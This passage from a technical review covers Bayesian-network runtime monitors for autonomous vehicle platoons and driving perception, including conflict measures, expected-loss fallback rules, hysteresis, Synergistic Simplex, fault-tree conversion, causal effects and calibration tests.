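P(both) = 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

conf = log₂(0.941 × 0.059 / 0.0099) ≈ 2.5

The readings are therefore about 5.6 times less probable together than if they were unrelated.

The measure proved useful in a medical network for diagnosing muscle disorders. Jensen and colleagues entered what an expert had told them was a complete set of normal findings, and the conflict was 23.3. They traced the problem to one measurement by calculating the conflict separately for different parts of the network. The expert had given 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

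The conflict measure is less useful for the OOD flag. If the network has no path between the flag and the distance reading, their conflict is exactly zero, which confirms that a normal distance doesn't contradict a flag. The conflict between a flag and a sign reading that agrees with the map is only 0.10, because flags on correctly read signs are common.

It is also unclear how large a value should cause concern. *Conflict and Surprise* (2013) notes that the measure's expected value depends on how closely the findings are related in the network. If they normally support one another strongly, even a value near zero could be unusual. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to interpret particular positive values.

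A positive value can also come from a rare but genuine event. Jensen and colleagues therefore check whether some hypothesis H explains the conflict, which it does if

log₂ [ P(H | x, …, y) / P(H) ] > conf(x, …, y)

In the platoon, H could be a fault in the leader's sensor. Suppose such a fault has a base rate of 1% and makes the sensor's output random. With this node in the network, the conflict between the readings is 2.0. The disagreement raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 32%, a factor of 32. Since log₂(32) is 5.0, which exceeds 2.0, a fault would explain the conflict. But the follower's sensor could equally be at fault, and a network with a fault node for only the leader's sensor leaves out that possibility. Even with a fault node for each sensor, identifying which one had failed would require a third measurement.

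## Choosing the vehicle's action from the posterior

The posterior gives a probability for each state, so the vehicle needs a rule for choosing an action from it. In Kabir and colleagues' method, the vehicle acts on the most probable state, or on the more safety-critical one if two states are about equally probable. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also use the most probable state, but elsewhere they say the vehicle switches to ACC whenever the monitor's p-value falls below 0.01. Under that rule, the posterior would not affect when the vehicle falls back to ACC.

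The rule fails when a less probable state is much more dangerous. If the network assigns 80% probability to S0 and 20% to S4, the follower continues driving despite a one-in-five chance that it is speeding and much too close to the leader. The tie-break doesn't help because the two probabilities are far from equal.

### The lowest expected loss

Decision theory offers an alternative that takes consequences into account. The designer assigns a loss to every combination of action a and state s, and the vehicle chooses the action with the smallest

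expected loss(a) = Σₛ P(s | evidence) × loss(a, s)

The next table applies this to the uncertain example from Kabir and colleagues. The probabilities are theirs, and the losses are illustrative. The table omits S4 because its probability was zero.

| State | Probability | Loss: continue | Loss: slow down | Loss: switch to ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0.53 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S1 | 0.13 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
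| S2 | 0.06 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| S3 | 0.01 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| S5 | 0.26 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Expected loss** | | **2.3** | **1.1** | **1.6** |

Under the most-probable-state rule, the follower continues driving, which is the worst of the three actions. Slowing down is the best because it does little harm even in the states that don't require it, and the states in which it is appropriate (S1 to S3) have a combined probability of only 20%. Splitting S2 into two states with the same losses would leave all three totals unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on how finely the designer divides the states.

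Kabir and colleagues assume that the outcome of every action is certain, but acknowledge that a better framework would handle uncertain effects. Expected loss can include these effects by averaging over possible outcomes as well as states. If hard braking has a 1% chance of causing a rear-end collision with a loss of 500, braking carries an extra expected loss of 5 in every state.

### When to stop trusting a sign

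The three-variable example needs only two losses. Suppose that a fallback costs 1 and fully prevents the harm from a misread, while trusting a misread costs 20. The vehicle should then fall back when

20 × P(misread) > 1, or P(misread) > 0.05

With the probabilities from the earlier examples, this gives:

| Evidence | P(misread) | Expected loss if the vehicle trusts the sign | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
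| No flag, no map | 2.1% | 0.41 | Trust it |
| Flag, no map | 9.5% | 1.9 | Fall back |
| Flag, map agrees | 0.6% | 0.11 | Trust it |
| No flag, map disagrees | 29% | 5.7 | Fall back |

Under the most-probable-state rule, a vehicle with only the flag as evidence would trust its reading of the sign, because a correct reading is still about ten times as likely as a misread. To make the vehicle fall back, a designer would have to raise the probability of a misread from 9.5% to more than 50%. Under the expected-loss rule, the loss value of 20 makes the vehicle cautious, so the probability can stay accurate.

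The 20 doesn't have to be exact. Without a map, the flag determines the action for any value between about 11 and 48. Below that range, the vehicle accepts even flagged signs, and above it the vehicle falls back at every sign, flagged or not.

A map that covers the road changes this picture. At a loss of 20, the vehicle falls back whenever the map disagrees and trusts the sign whenever the map agrees, with or without a flag. Over 10,000 images, the rules compare as follows:

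| Rule | Fallbacks | Misreads trusted | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fall back | 0 | 256 | about 5,100 |
| Fall back on a flag | 670 | 192 | about 4,500 |
| Fall back if the map disagrees | 730 | 13 | about 990 |

The flag alone reduces the loss by about an eighth, and the map reduces it by four fifths. The flag becomes useful again where the map is unreliable. At roadworks, the map agreed with only 30% of correct readings. When the map disagrees with a reading there, the chance of a misread is 13% if the reading is flagged and about 3% if it isn't. These figures fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, so the flag determines the vehicle's action in these cases.

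### How disruptive is a false fallback?

All of this depends on how disruptive a fallback is. Arshadizadeh and colleagues call a false fallback "non-disruptive", but they did not simulate any. The disruption depends largely on how much a follower has to widen its gap when it switches from CACC to ACC.

A platoon is string stable if a disturbance, such as a brief touch on the brakes, shrinks as it travels back from vehicle to vehicle. If the disturbance grows, light braking at the front can become hard braking at the back. An ACC follower needs a longer gap than a CACC follower to keep the string stable, because it has to wait until its own sensors detect a change.

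For one common ACC controller, a speed fluctuation with frequency ω (in radians per second) reaches the next vehicle multiplied by

1 / √(1 + ω²H²)

where H is the time gap in seconds. With H = 1.2, a fluctuation that repeats every ten seconds shrinks by about 20% at each vehicle. This assumes that the vehicle responds instantly to its controller. If the engine and brakes respond with a lag of τ seconds, the string is stable only if H ≥ 2τ. A lag of half a second therefore requires a gap of at least one second, and 1.2 seconds leaves some margin.

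At 90 km/h, a 1.2-second gap is 30 metres, while the gap in the platooning experiments was only 6 metres. A follower driving 7 km/h slower than the leader would take about 12 seconds to open the extra 24 metres, and every vehicle behind it would have to slow down too. Returning to 6 metres at the same rate would take another 12 seconds. If the leader is already driving at the speed limit, the follower would have to exceed it to catch up.

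*Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) simulates strings of 5 to 25 vehicles that lose up to 60% of their radio messages. A longer time gap made the strings more stable but reduced the number of vehicles the road could carry. The platoon in Arshadizadeh and colleagues' study follows at a constant distance, which was less stable in these simulations than following at a constant time gap.

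*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018) recommends the same time gap for every controller, because switching between different gaps can itself set off oscillations in traffic. A platoon that followed this advice would always have to keep gaps long enough for ACC, so it would lose much of the benefit of CACC.

The frequency of fallbacks also matters. Suppose that a follower makes one decision per sign, passes a sign every kilometre at 90 km/h and falls back whenever an image is flagged. With flags on 6.7% of images, it would leave CACC about six times an hour, and more than 90% of those fallbacks would be needless. In a platoon of ten followers with independent errors, at least one would fall back at each sign with a probability of 50%. The real figure would be lower because the followers see the same sign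 in similar light, but fallbacks would still disturb the platoon.

Staying in CACC with a slightly longer gap, like the intermediate step in the ConSerts of Reich and colleagues, would be less disruptive. Even if the radio fails, the follower can estimate the acceleration of the vehicle ahead from its own radar, so it can follow more closely than with ordinary ACC.

### Harm from needless braking

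Some of the platoon's other actions are riskier when unnecessary, most clearly hard braking. In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Amazon's self-driving company Zoox after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed the investigation, lists four crashes and three injuries for a fleet of 258 vehicles.

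Zoox updated its software and recalled the fleet because its vehicles could brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind (NHTSA, 2025). In the second situation, braking makes a collision more likely.

The numbers for ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking are larger but less certain. Carrier Management (2024) reports that an investigation of Honda's CR-V and Accord covers about 3 million vehicles. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints of needless braking in those models, and its combined records included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers another 295,125 Hondas and 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash. Honda suggested that some drivers may not have understood the system. Many drivers complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem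 or told them it was normal.

These reports describe possible links, not confirmed causes, and they don't count the collisions that the same systems prevented. They show that a designer should give needless braking a loss above zero, but not that automatic braking does more harm than good.

In a platoon, the loss could be higher than on an open road. At 90 km/h, a follower with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs a gap of 7.5 metres if the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop, but in the experiments it would have had only 6 metres. A false S4 could therefore cause the crash that the action for S4 is meant to prevent.

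### Milder responses

A choice between carrying on and falling back forces the vehicle to overreact to moderate doubt. Suppose it can also ease off towards the lowest plausible speed limit while staying in CACC. This costs 0.4 and prevents three quarters of the harm from a misread, so the expected losses are

trust the sign: 20 × P(misread)

ease off: 0.4 + 5 × P(misread)

fall back: 1

Easing off is the best choice when P(misread) is between about 2.7% and 12%. When there is a flag but no map, P(misread) is 9.5%, so the follower now eases off, with an expected loss of 0.88 instead of 1. The follower would never leave CACC because of a flag alone when it has no map, but it would still fall back if a map disagreed with the sign.

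The 2025 safety states already include some gradation, since the vehicle should continue with caution in S1 and drive cautiously in S2, but an out-of-distribution flag skips both states. Arshadizadeh and colleagues plan to extend the network to select countermeasures, and losses like these would be one way to do it.

### When to return to normal operation

A cleared flag is a poor reason to return to CACC. Once the follower has passed a sign, the monitor processes different input, so the absence of a flag doesn't show whether the classifier read that sign correctly. Under Kabir and colleagues' design, the follower stays in ACC until it can verify the condition that was in doubt. It could verify a speed limit from a new sign, a map or another vehicle's reading.

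The threshold for returning should also be lower than the threshold for leaving. Suppose that half of the fallback's cost of 1 comes from opening and closing the gap, and the other half from driving with a long gap until the next sign. A follower that is already in ACC has opened the gap and will have to close it sooner or later, so staying until the next sign costs only 0.5. It should stay if

20 × P(misread) > 0.5, or P(misread) > 0.025

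The follower therefore leaves CACC when the probability rises above 5% and returns when it falls below 2.5%. An unflagged reading of the next sign would bring the probability down to 2.1%, low enough for the follower to return. At 4%, it would stay in its current mode. This hysteresis prevents small changes in the evidence from causing repeated switches.

A minimum dwell time, the shortest time the vehicle must spend in a mode, provides further protection. If opening the gap takes 12 seconds and the follower may return to normal operation after five, it can start closing the gap before it has finished opening it, so the dwell time here should be at least 12 seconds. The dwell time should delay only the return to normal operation, because a follower that suddenly gets too close to the leader has to brake at once, however recently it changed modes.

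Some faults need a stricter condition. In the *Connected Dependability Cage*, a vehicle that can't resolve a problem itself can hand control to a remote operator, and it regains control only after the operator confirms that the problem is over. This is reasonable for a rare and serious fault but would be impractical for a doubtful sign every few kilometres.

### Synergistic Simplex

Engineers have long used a design called Simplex to switch between a capable but unverified controller and a simple one whose safety they can prove. In the version for perception, a safety layer uses lidar to look for obstacles that the learned system has missed. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

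y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for instance, the guarantee would cover a one-metre obstacle up to 80 metres away. This range determines how fast the vehicle can drive and still stop in time. The drawback is that the safety layer can only order a full stop, and it does so even for some obstacles that aren't in the vehicle's path.

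*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these unnecessary stops by letting the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer rejects a planned action, it first sends the planner the constraint that the action violated, such as the location of an obstacle. The vehicle uses the planner's new action if it passes the check and brakes otherwise.

The safety layer in turn uses the learned system's estimate of lane positions. It brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles elsewhere.

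They tested the lane information in a simulator, with ten runs for each design. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present:

| Design | Obstacle in the vehicle's lane | Obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in every run | Finished 10 of 10 runs |
| Earlier safety layer | Stopped without a collision | Finished 1 of 10 runs |
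| Safety layer with lane information | Stopped without a collision | Finished 7 of 10 runs |

The milder response made a large difference in the neighbouring-lane test, with no collisions. Completed runs took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 seconds with the learned system alone. The team tested the messages to the planner in a separate simulator, where the vehicle passed the obstacle and completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both directions together, and all the obstacles were stationary.

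Normally, designers keep learned outputs away from the safety layer because an error could spread to it. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee survives if the safety layer borrows only from functions that are independent of the one it checks. The guarantee covers failures of obstacle detection alone. If lane detection fails as well, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to a system failure, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both functions fail, the probability of a system failure is

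learned system alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

earlier safety layer: f₁

safety layer with lane information: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 0.90, 0.50 and 0.70.

How often both functions fail together is therefore important, and it can't be inferred from the definition of independence. Bansal and colleagues count two functions as independent if neither depends on the other's output. In their test, however, a single neural network produced both outputs from the same sensors, so one dark image could impair both. For the same reason, a stored map is better evidence than a second classifier for softening a platoon's response to a flag.

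### Fallbacks that address the wrong problem

A vehicle can fall back often without gaining anything. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated vehicles faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. These commands don't necessarily cause a collision, but they can make the trip fail. Each method had 108 runs:

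| Method | Average fallbacks per run | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 44% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 1.4 | 44% |
| Collision-avoidance method | 49.6 | 40% |
| Monitor that predicts both safety and trip completion | 5.4 | 73% |

The collision-avoidance method triggered the most fallbacks but didn't increase successful trips, because it didn't check for the faults the researchers introduced. Switching to ACC after a misread sign has a similar weakness, because it changes the following distance, but the error is in the speed limit.

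### The Connected Dependability Cage

The *Connected Dependability Cage* combines two monitors that lead to different fallbacks. One compares the objects that several AI models detect within a safe zone, an area around the vehicle that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance. If a model disagrees too much with the others, the vehicle leaves that model out and continues with the rest. The other monitor switches the vehicle to perception without AI when the scene is unfamiliar. This simpler system groups lidar points into clusters and identifies them by shape, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian.

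The researchers tried each monitor separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the first, they put a box in the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified the box as a truck, the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle, and the ID.3 made an emergency stop. With only two models, the monitor could detect the disagreement but could not use a majority vote to decide which model to leave out.

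In the test of the other monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car made an emergency stop. Neither test included the switch to the simpler system, which the researchers have not yet validated. They also have not published error rates for either monitor.

They then retrained the AI model on the recorded scene and repeated the test. The model now recognised the person, so the monitor raised no flag and there was no emergency stop. Better recognition had removed this fallback while the person was still lying in the road. The car's safety now depended on its ordinary driving functions, and the paper doesn't report whether they stopped the car.

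## Where the probabilities come from and how the network can be tested

An expected loss is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Engineers building a network like the platoon's can get these probabilities by asking experts, converting an existing safety analysis, or counting outcomes in test data. They can also use software that searches the data for a network structure. Most combine several of these methods.

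### Expert estimates and test counts

In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the network's arrows and to calculate the probabilities from data. Experts often know that one variable affects another without knowing by how much, and they note that expert estimates of probabilities are prone to bias. Data are less suited to drawing the arrows because a correlation between two variables doesn't show which one is the cause.

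Where data are scarce, an expert's estimate can still be a starting point. Suppose an expert puts the monitor's false-alarm rate at 5% and considers this guess worth 40 test images, which is 2 false alarms in 40. If a test then produces 30 false alarms on 400 correctly read signs, the combined estimate is

(2 + 30) / (40 + 400) ≈ 7.3%

The test alone gives 7.5%, so the guess hardly changes the estimate. With only 10 test images, the guess would have four times the weight of the data.

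Data are more likely to be scarce when a table is large, because each column describes a separate situation. The number of columns is found by multiplying together the number of values each parent can take. If the final node has six safety states and four yes-or-no parents, its table has 16 columns. Each column needs five probabilities (the sixth follows because they add up to one), so the table needs 80. Adding the weather as a parent with four values raises this to 64 columns and 320 probabilities.

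### From a fault tree to a CPT

Many manufacturers already have a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted "top event" back to its basic causes through AND and OR gates. Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, sets out the conversion. Each basic event becomes a node without parents, and its probability becomes the node's base rate. The top event becomes the final node, and each gate becomes a CPT:

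| Event A | Event B | P(output) with an AND gate | P(output) with an OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

If A and B are independent and have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the OR gate gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

Dai built a collision fault tree with 29 basic events and assigned their failure rates at random, within a total of 100 failures per billion hours. The Bayesian network converted from the tree gave the same collision probability, 0.001 over 10,000 hours. This confirms the conversion but not the failure rates, because the tree and network would have matched with any other set of rates.

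Dai also concludes that the perception system contributes most to the risk of a collision, with 46 of the 100 failures. But the rates were random, so this result mostly reflects how many basic events the tree has for each part of the vehicle. Of the 18 basic events that can cause a collision on their own, eight (44%) belong to the perception system.

Dai's other example is a network for failures of an object detector, with probabilities from a public driving dataset, earlier papers and experts. When the detector failed, the probability of adverse weather rose from 38% to 46%. In the fault tree, adverse weather alone is enough to cause a failure. If the network kept that rule, Bayes' rule would give

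P(failure) = 0.378 / 0.458 ≈ 0.83

No usable detector fails that often. A strict OR gate treats a condition that sometimes causes a failure as one that always does.

A noisy-OR gate avoids this by giving each cause its own probability of producing the failure:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − q₀) × Π (1 − qᵢ)

The noisy-OR formula gives the probability of a failure as 1 − (1 − q₀) ∏(1 − qᵢ), where the product covers the causes that are present, qᵢ is the chance that cause i produces a failure, and q₀ covers causes missing from the model. If bad weather causes a failure 5% of the time, occlusion 10% and unlisted causes 1%, the probability with both conditions present is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.15. Ten yes-or-no causes require 11 numbers, compared with 1,024 for a full probability table. The formula assumes that the causes act independently, so it will be wrong if, for example, rain is much more harmful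 at night.

### Automated valet parking

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) follow one hazard from the safety analysis to a network running in a simulated car. Their example is automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car finds its own way to a free space. The safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian unless it is standing still. Their method has five steps:

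1. List the car's abilities and the conditions that each one depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather, the lighting and the angle of the sun.
2. Choose a hazard, here a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace its causes and consequences in a fault tree.
3. Give each condition measurable limits. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the densest category of fog means visibility below 60 metres.
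4. Convert the tree into a Bayesian network. Experts supply the first CPTs, and engineers can refine them with simulation or operating data.
5. During the drive, enter current conditions such as weather, lighting and speed as evidence and calculate the posterior.

The posterior represents confidence in three parts of the safety argument: the training data, the robustness of the model and the adequacy of the tests. For robustness, the method uses dropout at runtime, as Gautam and colleagues did for the platoon. For the training data, it uses a coverage score, which is the number of relevant examples divided by the size of the dataset. This score can mislead. If 500 of 10,000 images show a relevant situation, the score is 0.05, and adding 10,000 irrelevant images would halve it even though the number of relevant images stayed the same.

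Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use decision trees to learn the limits of the ODD from simulations. Someone should review the learned rules, because they can contradict each other. In the published example, one rule puts a car travelling faster than 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. Another, for the same lighting, fog and sun, puts a car travelling faster than 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain is below a certain level. A car at 60 km/h in light rain satisfies both rules.

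For the demonstration, the network was connected to a car with a camera and lidar in CARLA, a driving simulator. A script changed the weather during the drive, and the network calculated a confidence value from inputs such as the weather, the type of road and the car's speed. Lighting is part of the method but is not listed among the inputs for this test.

The demonstration shows that a network derived from a hazard analysis can run in the control loop and respond to changing conditions. The researchers did not compare the confidence values with how often the detector missed a pedestrian, or with a simpler score, so it is unknown whether, or how well, a drop in confidence predicts failures.

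### Correlation and cause

A network that only estimates the vehicle's present state can have arrows in either direction, as long as the joint distribution is right. The direction matters when engineers want to predict the effect of a change. Gansch and colleagues use Pearl's notation, in which P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when X is observed to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x.

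One example is a camera system whose errors depend on brightness and weather. It misses 5.5% of objects overall and, according to the probability tables, 4.8% in bright scenes. An engineer who therefore set every scene to high brightness would raise the miss rate to 5.85% if the weather stayed the same. The rate is lower in bright scenes because they are mostly sunny, and sunny weather makes objects easier to detect for other reasons. The example also includes a realistic filter that can only partly adjust the brightness. Aiming for high brightness with this filter raised the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while aiming for medium brightness lowered it to 5.39%.

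The main example is a perception system with two sensors and a fusion step that combines them. Object size and occlusion affect sensor 1, while traffic density and distance affect sensor 2. Dense traffic also makes occlusion more likely, so it affects both sensors. A fault tree can't easily represent this shared influence because it treats its basic events as independent.

Gansch and colleagues also replaced the strict gates with imperfect ones. For instance, if both sensors miss an object, the fused system misses it 95% of the time instead of always. The probability that the system misses an object is 1.2 in 10,000 with the fault tree and 1.9 in 10,000 with the causal network's tables. Nearly all the increase comes from the new sensor tables, which allow errors even in good conditions. The shared effect of traffic density adds only about 6%.

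For each condition, they calculated the relative causal effect, which is the probability of a miss when the condition is set to a given value, divided by the probability when it is set to a normal reference value:

| Condition | Reference | Relative causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| High traffic density | Low density | 9.64 |
| Distant object | Close object | 5.36 |
| Largely occluded object | No occlusion | 3.95 |
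| Small object | Normal size | 2.66 |

The worst pair of conditions was dense traffic with a largely occluded object, which made a miss about 32 times as likely as when both were normal. This is because the pair impairs both sensors, and the fused system rarely misses an object unless both sensors miss it.

The analysis can also separate the routes by which a condition acts. About 82% of the effect of dense traffic came through sensor 2 alone, and 2% came through occlusion and sensor 1 alone. The rest came from the two routes acting together. An engineer who wants to make the system safer in dense traffic should therefore start with sensor 2.

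Confusing correlation with cause would also exaggerate the benefit of some improvements. Comparing unoccluded objects with all objects suggests that eliminating occlusion would cut misses by a factor of 2.49, but the causal calculation gives 1.97. Part of the apparent benefit arises because unoccluded objects also tend to be larger and in lighter traffic.

The numbers in both examples are illustrative and don't come from a real vehicle, so they show how the method works but not how dangerous dense traffic is. Gansch and colleagues leave validation with real data to future work, along with causal discovery, which uses algorithms to find or check the network's arrows.

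### Calibration on new drives

Engineers can check the probabilities, whatever their source, against drives that they did not use to build the network. The published platooning network gives S5 a probability of 54% when the flag is raised and the follower is within the limit. If S5 means that the classifier has failed, about 54 of every 100 sign readings made under those conditions should be wrong. Chance alone could put the count anywhere from about 44 to 64, so 100 readings would be enough to show that the 54% figure is wrong if the true rate were 10%, but not if it were 50%.

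Successive frames look alike, so the images should come from separate drives and each physical sign should count only once. Someone also has to record what each sign actually showed.

A network that ignored its evidence and always returned the base rate would be perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is not a sufficient test. The Brier score also improves when the network uses informative evidence. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

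### Removing one node at a time

The Brier score can also show what each piece of evidence contributes. The next table applies it to the earlier example with a flag and a map, using the same illustrative rates:

| Evidence used | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Flag and map | 0.0163 |
| Map only | 0.0175 |
| Flag only | 0.0246 |
| Neither | 0.0249 |

Removing the flag makes the score 7% worse, and removing the map makes it 50% worse. With the losses from the previous section, removing the flag wouldn't change the vehicle's action when the map is available. A test should therefore measure the effect on actions as well as on probabilities.

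To remove a node, engineers can leave it unobserved or rebuild the network without it, but setting the flag to "not raised" doesn't count as removal. Removing nodes one at a time can hide their value. If two monitors catch the same failures, removing either one changes little, even though removing both could be dangerous.

### False alarms and untested combinations

The monitor's false-alarm rate should be measured separately, on signs that the classifier read correctly. Measuring a rate of about 3% to within one percentage point requires around 1,100 independent signs. The validation images that Arshadizadeh and colleagues set aside would have been enough for at least a rough estimate.

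Tests should also cover combinations of evidence that are missing from the data. In the example by Gansch and colleagues, an engineer who measured the effects of dense traffic and occlusion separately and multiplied them would get a combined effect of 9.64 × 3.95 ≈ 38 instead of 32. This error is modest, but it could be much larger if two conditions interact strongly. One test is to withhold all the data for a combination, such as rain at night, build the network from the rest and compare its predictions with the withheld results.

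The platooning network's main inputs are the out-of-distribution flag, speed compliance, distance and detection quality. If each has two values, there are 16 combinations, and the 2025 scenarios cover four of them. Testing all 16 would be easy. If a larger network has too many combinations to test, engineers can choose cases so that, for any two inputs, every combination of their values appears at least once. For four inputs with two values each, five cases are enough.

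Some checks need no driving data. For example, a following vehicle shouldn't become more likely to be fully safe when it starts speeding, other things being equal. The published network fails this check when the out-of-distribution flag is raised.

### Closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop test, the network's output controls the vehicle, so each action affects the next measurements. This can reveal problems that single posteriors can't, such as a follower that repeatedly leaves and rejoins the platoon. Engineers should run the same scenarios with and without the flag and record collisions, the smallest gap, time spent over the real speed limit and the number of fallbacks. Scenarios with correctly read signs are as important as those with misreads, because they show how much false alarms disrupt driving.

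Testing for rare accidents takes many simulation runs. If no collision occurs in n independent runs, the true collision rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, so showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a collision. The result applies only to the kinds of scenario in the simulation.

The published platooning studies performed few of these tests:

| Test | What the platooning studies did |
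|---|---|
| Calibration on new drives | None compared the final probabilities with real outcomes. Gautam and colleagues fitted one input, the probability that the speed limit is right, to their classifier's results. |
| Removing one node at a time | Arshadizadeh and colleagues compared a raised flag with one that was not raised, but did not remove any node. |
| False-alarm rate | Arshadizadeh and colleagues showed two false alarms but gave no rate. |
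| New combinations of evidence | Kabir and colleagues published one case for each of the six states. The 2025 study kept the distance safe and the sensors in agreement throughout. |
| Closed-loop simulation | None reported what happened after the follower changed its behaviour. |

ReSonAte, the collision-risk method described earlier, comes closer to this standard because its developers compared its estimates with simulated collisions.

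### The case against a system-wide network

Herd and colleagues object that a system-wide network is hard to build and maintain. They also point out that manufacturers rarely have complete statistical evidence for an entire system, and that industry practice doesn't require it. Safety arguments usually combine numbers for some components with qualitative reasoning for the rest.

Their alternative, CUBICS, keeps a separate subjective-logic opinion for each component in each situation. To turn an opinion into a single probability, it assigns part of the uncertainty to success according to a base rate a:

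expected probability = belief + a × uncertainty

With a = 0.5, a situation with no data gets an expected probability of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1. When it is uncertain which situation the vehicle is in, CUBICS divides each new observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if a failure occurs when the probability is 80% for rain and 20% for dry weather, CUBICS adds 0.8 failures to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

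In a test with artificial data, the estimates approached the known failure rates of eight situations over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to an object detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images with labels for weather and time of day. These are the results for detecting people in the validation images:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected probability of detection | Uncertainty |
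|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detection rate in fog at dawn or dusk is much lower than the pooled figure. But that estimate is based on only 22 people, and its uncertainty of 0.083 is larger than it looks. Even if the 22 results are independent, the corresponding probability distribution gives a detection rate between about 10% and 44%, and results for people in the same image may not be independent.

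When Herd and colleagues combined the situations into one overall estimate, they got the same 0.653 as from pooling but with 21 times as much uncertainty, because the result also reflected the situations with little data. Changing the base rate a from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for clear days by only 0.0004, but raised the one for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.22 to 0.28. In the most extreme case, the test images contained a single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. CUBICS gave an expected detection rate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, where a simple count would have given zero.

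Mislabelled evidence can make a wrong estimate look well supported. To imitate a vehicle that misjudges the weather, Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into the record for fog at dawn or dusk. They report that uncertainty increases as more evidence is mislabelled, but by their formula it must fall in the record that receives the extra data. Moving 10% of the clear-day results would raise the estimated detection rate in fog from 0.25 to 0.63 and cut the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.0045.

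### How defenders of the network can reply

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of situations in CUBICS also grows quickly as context dimensions are added, because it is the product of the number of values in each dimension. Six dimensions with four values each would give 4,096 situations, with an average of only six of the 24,650 people in the validation images per situation. Herd and colleagues suggest factored models, which don't need a separate entry for every combination, and a Bayesian network is one such model.

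Keeping components separate doesn't remove the dependencies between them either. In the general method, CUBICS multiplies separate opinions about weather and time of day, which assumes that the two are independent. If fog occurs 2% of the time and dawn or dusk makes up 10% of driving, multiplication gives 0.2% for the two together. But if half of all fog occurs at dawn or dusk, the true figure is 1%. An arrow between the two variables would correct this. Darkness can also impair the sign reader and a camera-based distance sensor together, so treating their records as independent will underestimate how often both fail.

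Designers can also adopt the most useful part of CUBICS. Its subjective-logic opinions correspond to ordinary probability distributions over a success rate, so designers can store the counts behind each CPT column as well as the percentage. Engineers could then see where they need more data.

The objection is strongest against a single network for an entire vehicle. The platooning network has only about a dozen nodes, and its difficulty is the lack of measurements rather than its size. A sensible compromise for a follower would be a small network that combines the sign reading, flag, map, speed and distance, with CUBICS supplying separate records for different conditions.

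### What safety standards ask for

Three standards cover much of this topic. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its specification or performance is inadequate, as when a classifier misreads a dark sign. Its guidance extends to operation, with a clause on what manufacturers should observe in the field and how they should evaluate and resolve problems. Dai notes that the standard doesn't prescribe a specific quantitative method. It is under review.

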